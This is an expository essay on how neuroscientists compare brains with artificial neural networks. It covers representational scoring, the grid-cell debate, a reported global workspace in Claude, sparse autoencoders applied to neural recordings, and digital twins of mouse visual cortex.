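The brain's objectives are less well understood than its learning rules. The mouse experiment does not help much, because the researchers set the objective themselves by rewarding a particular pattern of activity. It does not show what objective, if any, the same neurons have when a mouse is looking around without a task.

An unknown objective also makes the learning rule harder to identify. Nayebi and colleagues' classifiers did worst when trained on deep networks and tested on shallow ones that had learned an easier task, and when trained on networks that learned with labels and tested on networks that learned without them, by matching altered versions of the same image. Objectives evidently affect the statistics that researchers would use to identify a rule, and animals do much of their learning without labels.

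Brains may not have a single objective. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but Zador points out that the genome specifies wiring rules and not, at least directly, principles of optimisation. A set of learning rules could survive because it worked well enough, without lowering any one quantity that a scientist could write as a formula. If so, Lillicrap and Kording's question of which loss function produced a recorded representation might have no right answer.

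## Whether brains and networks arrive at the same representations

Brains and artificial networks could learn by different rules, for different objectives, and still represent the world in similar ways. If they do, a feature found in a network, where searching is easy, is a good guess about what to look for in a brain. How good the guess is depends on what the two share. They might distinguish between the same things, contain single units and cells that respond alike, or carry out the same computation, and evidence for one of these similarities is often weak evidence for the others.

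### Scoring a network against a brain

Most comparisons use a method with four steps:

1. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, and record the activity of both.
2. For some of the images, they fit a linear regression that predicts each recorded cell's response from a weighted sum of the activities in one layer of the network.
3. They use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
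4. They correct for noise, since a cell responds a little differently each time it sees the same image.

A common correction is

score = (correlation of prediction with recording) / √(correlation between repeated recordings)

If a cell's responses to two showings of the same images correlate at 0.64, even a perfect model of the cell would correlate with the responses to a single showing at only √0.64 = 0.8, the noise ceiling. A network whose predictions correlate at 0.6 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after dividing by this ceiling.

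In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the activity of cells in a monkey's higher visual cortex. This suggested that engineers could improve models of the brain just by building better classifiers. Schrimpf and colleagues later gathered such tests into a public benchmark, Brain-Score. The ranking has since become less informative. Conwell and colleagues (2023), cited by Lampinen and colleagues, found surprisingly little difference in how well networks with different architectures match the brain, so the scores can't show which of them the brain resembles. By 2025, Feather and colleagues were calling for models to match behaviour as well as brain activity.

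The regression also does not penalize a network for features that the brain lacks, even thousands of them, because it can give a weight of zero to any unit that does not help the prediction.

The noise ceiling can also make an incomplete model look complete. Many researchers estimate the ceiling by using one animal's activity to predict another's, assuming that no model should do better than a second brain. Suppose half the variation in an animal's recordings follows a pattern that all animals share, and the other half reflects a computation that each animal encodes in its own way. Another animal's activity then predicts half the variation. A model that contains only the shared pattern also predicts half, so it gets a perfect score despite lacking the computation.

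This may be happening with language. Lampinen and colleagues cite Tuckute and colleagues (2025), who found that people's brain responses to language share a few important dimensions, but these leave out most of the explainable variation within a single person. Some of the remaining variation could affect how each person understands a sentence, and a score with a ceiling based on other people's responses would not show whether a model had captured it.

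### Evidence that they converge

Edge detectors are the oldest example of a representation found in both brains and networks. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and so do units in the early layers of image classifiers. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) point out in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that engineers modelled convolutional networks on findings about the visual system. The two cases are therefore not entirely independent, although the architecture does not specify that units should detect edges.

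Olshausen and Field had reached the same result more simply in the 1990s. Without using labels or a task, they looked for a way to describe natural images with only a few active elements at a time. The resulting elements were small patches of edge, much like the preferred stimuli of cortical cells. Edge detectors therefore seem to be a good solution for almost any system that has to encode natural images efficiently. We can safely expect to find them in a new animal or network, but for the same reason, finding them in two systems is weak evidence that the systems learn in the same way or have the same objective.

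A more impressive example would be a feature that researchers found in a network first. The high-low frequency units in InceptionV1, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, may qualify. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2023) describes cells that respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and to a texture in the other, wherever the texture's stripes or spots fall. In natural images that excited these cells, the line between the two parts tended to coincide with the edge of an object, where the fineness of detail changes. This is close to what the network units detect. The findings aren't quite the same, because Ding and colleagues defined the cells as responding regardless of the texture's exact position, while researchers defined the network units by the contrast in detail. Ding and colleagues also didn't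 trace the wiring that produces the response, which researchers can do in the network.

Hosseini and colleagues looked for shared representations without naming features in advance. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), they chose one group of sentences and images whose similarities to one another were consistent across many successful networks, and another group whose similarities varied between networks. The networks predicted human brain responses better for the first group. Apparently, the aspects of a representation that networks share with each other also tend to be the ones they share with the brain. If so, researchers could check whether a feature is common across networks before looking for it in an animal.

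*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim, that as models get larger and better, they increasingly agree on which inputs are alike, even when one model learned from images and another from text. The paper proposes that this happens because all the data come from the same world, and better models capture more of its structure. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory gives a more modest reason to expect some agreement. In their theory, the architecture of a flexible network that starts with small weights affects only the overall scale of the distances between its hidden representations.

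Work from 2025 gives two reasons for caution about such claims. Two systems can have different representations and still do the same thing, as Braun and colleagues' networks showed. Similarity between representations may also come mostly from the simplest or most common features, which Lampinen and colleagues suggest as one explanation for Conwell's result. Convergence would then be real but mostly limited to those features, and it would be weakest for the features that are hard to compute, where neuroscientists most want help.

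### Evidence that they differ

Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that good predictions on a set of natural photographs do not show which properties of the images the predictions depend on. An object's shape, texture and background are correlated in photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Psychologists separate such properties with controlled experiments, and in many of these the networks do not reproduce the human results. For example, people shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin usually call it a cat, while many image classifiers trained on ImageNet call it an elephant.

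In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, McDermott and colleagues found a way to generate such failures for any network. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as identical. The researchers measured the activity that a photograph or a recorded word produced in one layer, then adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. The network gave the adjusted noise the same label as the original, but when the researchers used late layers, people often could not recognise it.

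These metamers also explain why regression misses the problem. If two inputs produce the same activity in a layer, any regression from that layer must predict the same brain response to both. If the brain responds differently to them, the network's score will fall, but only if the test includes metamers, and ordinary photographs include none. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, so each network had learned to ignore differences that most other networks do not ignore. This fits Hosseini's result fairly well, since the features that networks do not share with each other also tend not to be shared with people.

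Doerig and colleagues accept such mismatches but call them signposts. If small changes to an image fool a network and not a person, the network lacks something that the visual system has, and researchers should find out what. They borrow from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of assumptions that they keep and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they test. When planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before questioning Newton's laws. Similarly, a network's failure refutes its particular combination of architecture, objective and data, but not the idea of modelling brains with networks.

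This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on Lakatos's other requirement, which Doerig and colleagues accept. A programme deserves support only while it keeps producing new predictions, some of which turn out to be true. Otherwise researchers could treat any mismatch as a signpost indefinitely. Grid cells are the case in which neuroscientists have argued most thoroughly about whether networks have predicted anything about brains that researchers had not already built in.

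### What grid cells do

Each grid cell in a rat's brain becomes active when the rat is at any of many places in a room, and those places form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, where each place cell is typically active at one or a few places. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in one module have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts, and the spacing of the pattern grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

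Neuroscientists largely agree that grid cells are for path integration, which is how an animal walking in the dark can keep track of where it is by adding up its own movements. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor from the brain region that contains grid cells disrupted them but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

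A corridor with numbered positions shows why the arrangement suits the task. Suppose one module has three cells, each active at every third position, and another has five cells, each active at every fifth. With the cells numbered from 0, position 8 activates cell 2 in the first module and cell 3 in the second, which are the remainders when 8 is divided by 3 and by 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, these two remainders identify the position, so eight cells can tell 15 positions apart, whereas place cells that are each active at one position would need 15. One step forward from any position moves the activity in each module on by one cell, returning to cell 0 after the last, so position 9 activates cells 0 and 4. If each cell were instead active at several unrelated positions, the code could be just as compact, but the animal would have to learn a separate rule for every combination of active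 cells.

### Whether training produces them

Several groups trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself over time, to do path integration, and found units with grid-like patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, developed a mathematical theory of why this happens. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they add that the patterns are hexagonal when the units cannot have negative activity, and that the trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models. This looked like a clear success for the approach Lillicrap and Kording favour, because training a network on the animal's task seemed to produce the animal's representation.

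Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested how general the result was by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received the starting position and velocities of a simulated animal moving around a square room 2.2 metres across, and had to report where the animal was. They varied the architecture, the optimizer, the random seed and, most importantly, the form the network's answer had to take, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grids before. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

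Most of the networks learned the task, but few developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended on the output they were trained to produce. Grid-like units did not develop in networks trained to output coordinates, or in networks trained to reproduce simulated place cells that each had a single smooth bump of activity. They did develop when each simulated place cell had a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition.

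Sorscher's theory explains why the ring matters. Training strengthens most whichever spatial frequency is strongest in the targets, where the frequency k is high for closely spaced patterns and 0 for uniform activity. In one dimension, and leaving out a constant factor, the strength of frequency k in a target with a ring is

αₑσₑ × exp(−σₑ²k²/2) − αᵢσᵢ × exp(−σᵢ²k²/2)

Here αₑ and σₑ are the height and width of the bump, and αᵢ and σᵢ those of the inhibition. For a bump with height and width 1, and inhibition half as high and twice as wide, the strengths are:

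| Frequency k | Bump only | Bump with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

With the bump alone, the strongest frequency is 0, and no repeating pattern forms. With the inhibition, the strongest frequency is close to 1, which gives a pattern that repeats about every 6 units of distance. The spacing therefore depends on the widths the programmer chose. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, the width of the bump set the spacing, and nearly every network developed a single module instead of several. When they gave the simulated place cells bumps that varied realistically in size and number, the networks still learned to navigate but no longer developed grid cells.

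Grids depended on the exact shape of the function, not just its general form. The published descriptions specified a difference of two Gaussian curves of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a slightly different function. Networks trained with the published function developed no grids. Of 1,086 runs within the range where the theory allowed grids, only one did better than runs with the original code, and two others with the same settings as that run but different random seeds did poorly.

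Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the critics' simulations have to be read alongside the published theory, which sets out when grid cells should appear. That is a fair answer to the charge of fragility, because networks that violate a theory's conditions don't refute it. It is a weaker answer to the finding that most runs failed within the permitted range.

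The critics published two replies in 2023. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeat that networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers build it in by means unrelated to path integration. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* concludes that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

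Dorrell and Whittington accept part of each side's case. They don't think sensitivity to settings is a decisive objection, because the brain could have the right settings. They consider the inhibitory ring a more serious problem, since place cells in the hippocampus do not appear to have one. They also note that when researchers drop path integration and require only an efficient code that reproduces place cells without the ring, the resulting grids point in two directions, 30 degrees apart, whereas real grid cells in a module all line up. Requiring path integration as well makes the grids line up, so the task explains their alignment, which is important, but not their hexagonal pattern.

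Dorrell and Whittington read the literature as showing that several modules of aligned hexagonal cells appear when a model has to do path integration, encode position precisely in a way that a nonlinear decoder can read, and keep activity low and never negative. They helped to develop models of this kind, so they are not neutral judges. Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed a similar list in 2022, including path integration, non-negative activity and a very large number of distinguishable positions. This kind of explanation does not yet work well for one type of real cell, which responds to a grid of places only when the animal faces a particular direction.

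The two sides are therefore closer than their exchange suggests, since few now claim that path integration alone produces grid cells. But the people who listed the further requirements already knew what grid cells look like, and Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that trained networks would have predicted grid cells beforehand. Hand-built models of how grid cells might be wired have a better record. They predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship in different environments and during sleep, and later recordings confirmed it.

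### A near-perfect score with few grid cells

The dispute also raises a question about the scoring method. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks trained with the inhibitory ring predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet when Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks of this kind, they found few grid cells, usually in one module. If grid cells are the most distinctive feature of this part of the brain, it is odd that networks with so few of them score so well.

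Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the networks with the most varied activity score best, whatever that activity represents, because a regression with more independent patterns to combine can fit more cells. They measured variety with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Two components with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82 ≈ 1.2, and two with variances of 5 each give 100/50 = 2. Among the architectures they trained, those with higher ratios had higher published scores. They call this preliminary, since they lacked the original analysis code and compared only a few architectures, but two other groups soon reported the same tendency for vision in macaques and hearing in humans.

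Schaeffer and colleagues expect brains and networks to share the abstract variables that a task requires, but usually not the activity of single cells. Any system that finds ripe apples in photographs will represent round red objects somehow, but it could spread that information over a population of cells in countless ways. Energy costs and evolutionary history influence which way the brain uses, while the network's way depends on the details of gradient descent. The theory of linear networks suggests the same division between task variables and single-cell activity.

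### A workspace in language models

A recent comparison concerns the role that some representations play, rather than matching brain cells with network units. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious and happens in separate, specialised systems. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all these systems can read it. A person can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) claims that Claude has something similar.

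They began with the property that is easiest to define in a language model, which is whether it could put a piece of information into words. Let h be the activity at some layer, and let h_final be the activity at the last layer, now or later in the text. The researchers calculated how a small change in h affects h_final, and averaged over positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The Jacobian lens multiplies the activity h by J and then applies the model's last step for choosing words. This gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. The researchers average J across texts because, in any single text, a pattern of activity may affect a word for reasons peculiar to that text. The lens assigns a direction to each word, and the J-space is the activity that a few of these directions can account for. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance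 in a layer.

Some of their experiments tested whether this small part has special influence. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. Exchanging the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". They then took the model's whole representation of a concept and split it into a part inside the J-space, with about 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it with the rest. After scaling the parts to the same size, they used each to try to change the answer:

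| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word's own lens direction | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |

The J-space affects what the model says partly by construction, since the researchers chose it for that. The more interesting results concern tasks where the model does not say the word. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named French as the language and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions, to near zero under the heaviest removal, but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice answering almost unaffected. Performance on mathematical problems fell much less if the model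 could write out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

They also looked for ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change in the brain when something becomes conscious. They fed the model blends of two country names, ranging from entirely one to entirely the other. In early layers, the activity changed gradually with the blend. In layers from a little over a third of the way through the model onward, it switched abruptly from one country to the other.

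Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, call the work a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They are especially struck that nobody designed the model to have a workspace. Their expertise makes their opinion valuable, but the commentary isn't an independent replication. Anthropic invited it, and the researchers added some analyses, including those on ignition, after Dehaene and Naccache raised questions about an early draft. Others can at least try the lens themselves, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example on an open model.

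The study compared Claude with a theory of the brain, not with brain recordings, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that not all neuroscientists accept the theory. If the theory is wrong about people, the results still describe Claude but don't show anything it has in common with people. Even if the theory is right, a similar role doesn't imply a similar mechanism. In the theory, loops in the brain keep information active, whereas activity moves only forwards within a single pass through Claude's layers. Claude can also use attention to retrieve its earlier internal activity, so its workspace doesn't have to keep information as a person's working memory does. The researchers also didn't show that the rest of Claude consists of separate specialised systems, which a workspace is supposed to connect.

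The capacity may differ too. About 25 word directions were active at once, compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. Many of those words describe the same idea, however, and later analyses suggested roughly six separate ideas across the layers. The model performed somewhat worse when it had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, as people do, but it is unclear whether the limits are alike. The method could also bias these results, because the lens can detect only concepts named by a single word or piece of a word, and it may fail in the early layers, where it finds little. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

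The work raises the question of whether the brain's workspace uses dedicated cells or particular directions of activity in shared cells. Dehaene and Naccache originally predicted that the workspace would depend partly on particular cells, with long fibres that connect distant areas. In Claude, the same units carry both the J-space and everything else, and only the direction of the activity differs. They still think dedicated cells are likely in the brain, because its connections are subject to physical constraints that a computer does not have. But they note that some recordings from the prefrontal cortex hint at overlapping directions, and that recording from large numbers of cells there could show which arrangement the brain uses.

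## Using interpretability tools on brain recordings

To find out whether the brain's workspace uses its own cells or directions of activity in shared cells, neuroscientists would have to look for such directions in brain recordings. Researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders to look for directions in a model's activity. The idea behind sparse autoencoders came from research on vision, and neuroscientists have begun to use them on brain recordings.

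### From visual cortex to language models

Horace Barlow and David Field proposed that the brain describes what it senses with a few active elements out of a large set. The edge detectors that Bruno Olshausen and Field obtained from natural images in 1996 supported the idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* writes the problem they were solving as

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

Here h is a small patch of an image, written as a list of numbers, D is a table whose columns are the elements, and z gives the strength of each element in that patch. Engineers working on signals such as sound studied the same problem. A sparse autoencoder also solves it, but h is a layer's activity instead of an image patch.

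Older methods search for the best z separately for every h, which takes too long for a language model. An autoencoder instead learns weights that compute z in one step, which is faster but can be less accurate. In the earlier example of three features stored in two units, features A and B each read as only 0.5 when both were fully present. Those values reproduce only half of the activity, so a search would raise both to nearly 1. An autoencoder can learn other weights, but none that give the right values for every feature alone and every pair. Brain recordings are usually much smaller than the activity of a language model, so the slower search may be practical for neuroscientists.

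To use sparse autoencoders, neuroscientists would also have to drop the common assumption that a recording has fewer underlying factors than neurons. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that they usually try to explain recordings with this smaller set of factors, whereas a sparse autoencoder extracts more factors than there are neurons.

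### Combinations of cells in monkeys and people

Many cells in the brain respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues asked whether combinations of cells are easier to interpret than single cells. They measured interpretability by taking the five images that most activated a cell or combination and calculating how similar those images were.

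A second network judged the similarity, but it is only a rough substitute for human judgement. In an experiment used to check its judgements, people saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then guessed which of two new images would activate it. Agreement between the network and the people reached 0.71 for early layers of an image classifier, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1.

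Their main way of finding combinations was K-means, a simple method that sorts images into groups with similar patterns of activity and takes each group's average pattern as a direction. In the image classifier, these directions were more interpretable than single units, and slightly more so than the features of a sparse autoencoder. Klindt and colleagues then applied K-means to three sets of brain recordings:

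| Recordings | Images |
|---|---|
| 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects | 447 faces and 932 other objects |
| 159 neurons in a macaque face area | 2,100 human and monkey faces |
| Functional MRI of eight people | 9,000–10,000 photographs |

In all three sets, the combinations were more interpretable than single cells or single points in the MRI scans. In the first set, some combinations corresponded to faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. The team that collected the second set had concluded that individual neurons encode separate, meaningful properties of faces, but Klindt and colleagues found that combinations matched such properties even better.

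K-means groups images that produce similar brain activity. The second network also represents the images in each group similarly, which the grouping method does not guarantee. But the same gap between combinations and single units appeared in untrained networks, so it does not establish that learning has stored features in superposition.

In the MRI data, the combinations also matched better than single points across people and across scanning sessions. This could mean they are closer to the brain's real features, but averaging out noise would also improve the match. If half the variation at each point is noise that changes between sessions, the responses of one point in two sessions correlate at 0.5. The average of ten points with the same signal and independent noise correlates at 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91. Comparing the combinations with plain averages of neighbouring points would help separate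 the two explanations.

### A sparse autoencoder inside a model of mouse recordings

Researchers can also apply the tool to a network that has learned from recordings. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, did this with POYO+, a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that predicts what a mouse is seeing or doing from the activity of its visual cortex. POYO+ learned from recordings of 256 mice, made by calcium imaging, in which active cells glow more brightly. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

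1. They took the 64 numbers that POYO+ computes just before its output.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite these as 192 features, of which it kept the 20 most active at any moment.
3. They passed the reconstruction on to the output in place of the original numbers, and measured how well POYO+ still performed.

Most of their tests used striped patterns that drifted across a screen in one of eight directions and at one of five frequencies.

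| Prediction | POYO+ alone | With the autoencoder | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the stripes | About 45% | Above 40% | 12.5% |
| Frequency of the stripes | About 45% | Above 40% | 20% |
| Running speed (R²) | 0.57 | About 0.52 | 0 |

Freeman and colleagues describe performance as preserved. A drop of five percentage points is modest, but it is about 15% of POYO+'s advantage over guessing for direction and 20% for frequency.

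In return, the features were more selective. The median feature responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 90% for the original numbers. Removing features for stripes at 0° made POYO+ much worse at recognising that direction but hardly any worse at recognising the others. The stimuli helped the autoencoder separate the features because every direction appeared with every frequency. Zhao notes that, without further assumptions, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

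POYO+'s internal activity also contained information about cell type, which the model was not trained to report. A decoder could use this activity to tell whether a recording came from VIP or SST cells, two types of inhibitory neuron. Removing the features associated with SST cells lowered the decoder's accuracy for those cells from 73% to 56% without affecting its accuracy for VIP cells. Some accuracy remained because a few features carried information about both types. The features associated with VIP cells had stronger negative links with particular directions. This is reassuring because it fits what is already known about these cells, but it is not a new finding about mice.

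The features are better evidence about POYO+ than about the visual cortex. Freeman and colleagues labelled them by POYO+'s predictions about the stripes, not by the stripes the mouse saw. They concentrated on confident predictions, but POYO+ was wrong more than half the time overall. The features also come one step before POYO+'s output, so they are bound to be related to it, and they reveal little about how the cortex works out the direction of movement. Removing a feature changes what POYO+ predicts but has no effect on the mouse. Testing a claim about the mouse would require finding which cells drive the feature and silencing them.

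Labelling features is also harder with recordings than with text. A person can read the sentences that activate a language model's feature and often see what they have in common. Brain activity can't be read this way, so researchers have to relate it to something else they measured, such as the stimulus or running speed. A feature that reflected thirst would stay unlabelled if nobody had measured thirst.

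### Training a digital twin

While POYO+ predicts the stimulus from brain activity, a digital twin predicts how each recorded neuron will respond to whatever the animal sees. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built a twin of mouse visual cortex with four parts in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. One part uses the mouse's eye movements to calculate what reaches its eye. Another uses running and pupil size to estimate how active and alert the mouse is. A large shared core turns both into 512 visual features, and a readout predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features at one place in the field of view.

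They first trained all four parts together on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. For a new mouse, they kept the core unchanged and fitted only the other parts.

The training objective has to allow for the fact that active neurons also vary more. Let p be the predicted activity and r the recorded activity. The loss, which comes from the Poisson distribution for random counts, is

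loss = p − r × ln(p)

The derivative of the Poisson loss with respect to the twin's prediction p is 1 − r/p, where r is the neuron's actual response. If the twin predicts 1 and the response is 3, the derivative is −2. If it predicts 20 and the response is 22, the derivative is only −0.1, because a miss of 2 is normal for such an active neuron. Half the squared error would have a derivative of −2 in both cases. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the Poisson loss gave 9.6% better accuracy than squared error.

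With the shared core, predictions for natural videos reached a median score of 0.65 in all four new mice after less than 30 minutes of training data, while twins trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. The score is a correlation, corrected for noise in the recordings. Squaring it gives about 0.42, so the predictions left more than half of a typical neuron's predictable variation unexplained.

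The twins also predicted responses to stimuli unlike any in their training, including flashing dots, moving noise and small drifting patches of stripes, so they had not merely memorised responses to videos. For the patches, 16 minutes of natural video was enough for a score of 0.55.

### Experiments on the twin and checks in the animal

Researchers can show a twin far more stimuli than an animal would sit through. For example, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* studies cells that respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and a texture in the other. To find out which level of detail each part responds to most strongly, the researchers filled that part with 10,000 random pieces of photographs, left the other part unchanged, and correlated the fineness of detail with the response predicted by a model of the neurons. Showing an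 animal all 20,000 images at one per second would take more than five hours for a single cell.

Such predictions need to be checked in real animals. Wang and colleagues measured how about 30,000 neurons in three mice responded to moving noise patterns at different angles, then ran the same test on the twins, which had learned only from natural videos. For the 11% of neurons that the twin rated most selective, the twin's preferred angle differed from the real neuron's by a median of 4°. Under a looser standard that included 43% of neurons, the difference was 7°. This agreement is impressive, but it leaves out the more weakly tuned majority and concerns a kind of tuning that neuroscientists already knew how to measure.

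In a closed-loop experiment, also called an inception loop, researchers record from an animal, train a twin on the recordings, and have a computer design an image that should strongly excite one cell in the twin. They then show that image to the same animal and record from the real cell to test whether it also responds strongly.

An invented case shows why a closed-loop test may not settle Olah's doubt about whether the neuron responds to everything in such an image. Suppose a cell responds to a stripe with an activity of 3 and ignores dots, but in the training videos every stripe appears with a dot. As with the snout and ear units, training could split the credit, so that the twin's response is

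1.5 × stripe + 1.5 × dot

The designed image will contain a stripe and a dot. The twin predicts a response of 3 and the real cell gives 3, which appears to confirm that the cell responds to both. For the stripe alone, the twin predicts 1.5 but the cell still gives 3, so the dot added nothing to its response. A closed-loop experiment can therefore answer Olah only if researchers also test the parts of the image that they want to make claims about.

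The weights a twin learns can also be checked against anatomy. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then used an electron microscope to trace the cells and connections in the same piece of brain. Wang and colleagues' twin of this mouse had no anatomical information. Yet from the 512 weights it had learned for each neuron, a classifier could predict the neuron's visual area with 68% accuracy (25% by chance, with four areas) and its cell type with 32% accuracy (9% by chance, with 11 types). Recordings from deeper cells are noisier, and cell types lie at different depths, so the classifier might only have detected depth. But the weights still improved its predictions when it was also given each neuron's depth.

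Researchers can still run unlimited experiments on the digital twin, but they can't check the results in the original mouse because the microscopy destroyed its brain. Their confidence has to come from how well similar twins have predicted results in living mice.

Companies make larger claims. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls its model, which predicts human brain responses to almost any sight or sound, a digital twin, and says researchers can use it to test theories without human subjects. A model can show researchers what to look for, but they still have to look for it in people. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about their own digital twin, which covers only parts of the visual system in mice that watch a screen without performing a task.

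### A brain and a model that nobody understands

In The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador (2026) warns that neuroscientists may end up understanding neither the brain nor their model of it. Like Lillicrap and Kording, he thinks understanding requires compression. Hodgkin and Huxley's theory of the nerve impulse has four variables, so a person can work through it mentally, but nobody can do that with a large network. He finds it ironic that researchers built networks as models of the brain and now need sparse autoencoders to model those networks. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick puts it more bluntly: "You can't explain one black box with another black box."

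Zador's best evidence comes from astronomy. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, all produced by Newton's law of gravitation:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to report the force on each planet, its answers implied different force laws for different subsets of the data. It had apparently learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the solar systems it had seen. Similarly, a digital twin could predict neurons' activity well without using anything like the cortex's method.

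Researchers can't run quite the same test on a digital twin, because no one knows what law it should have found. The nearest substitute is to test the twin on new kinds of stimuli, and Wang's did fairly well. The Transmitter's *Trading places* explains why a stricter test is needed. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so a program might use headaches to predict which patients will improve. If doctors treated the headaches, the prediction would fail, but the patients would still improve. A causal explanation has to keep working when someone intervenes on the system, and Wang's tests changed what the mice saw without intervening on their brains. If a twin also predicted what happens when experimenters silence a group of cells, that would be better evidence that it shares a mechanism with the brain.

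One reply to Pavlick is that a twin is less of a black box than a brain, because researchers can record everything in it, repeat any experiment and undo any change, none of which they can do in a mouse. But complete access to the microprocessor did not reveal how it worked, and access to a twin may not either. *Trading places* adds that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit grows exponentially with its size. There are about a million ways to choose which of 20 cells to silence, and about 10¹⁸ for 60 cells. A twin makes it feasible to test a million combinations, but not 10¹⁸. Many circuits may be easier to understand than the worst case.

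A model can help people find a short explanation even if the model itself is not one. Using data from the MICrONS mouse, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses to natural videos tend to be connected, both within a visual area and between areas. The weights of Wang's twin helped show this, because they predicted connections beyond what the physical closeness of the cells' branches could explain. The idea did not come from the twin, since earlier studies had found the same tendency in smaller samples. But the result fits in one sentence, and people can check it against the wiring without understanding the twin's core.

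Zador expects that the public would accept predictions without understanding if they led to better drugs, but he defends understanding because it carries over to new problems. For example, Hubel and Wiesel's work on cells that respond to edges later inspired convolutional networks. According to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, models trained on neural activity can partly generalise across species, brain regions and tasks, which suggests that common rules exist. It is still unclear whether people will be able to extract those rules in a usable form.

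### What carries over to a living brain

The methods of analysis carry over most easily, because K-means or a sparse autoencoder can run on any table of activity. So do hypotheses, such as a feature or a wiring rule that someone first noticed in a model, and the standards of evidence that separate information a system contains from information it uses. The conditions that make these methods work so well on artificial networks mostly do not:

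| In an artificial network or a digital twin | In a living brain |
|---|---|
| Researchers record every unit | They record a sample of the cells |
| The same input can produce exactly the same activity each time | Activity varies between repetitions, and a neuron's role can change with the situation |
| They can replace one pattern of activity with another and then undo the change | Such replacements are often technically impossible, and some interventions do lasting damage |

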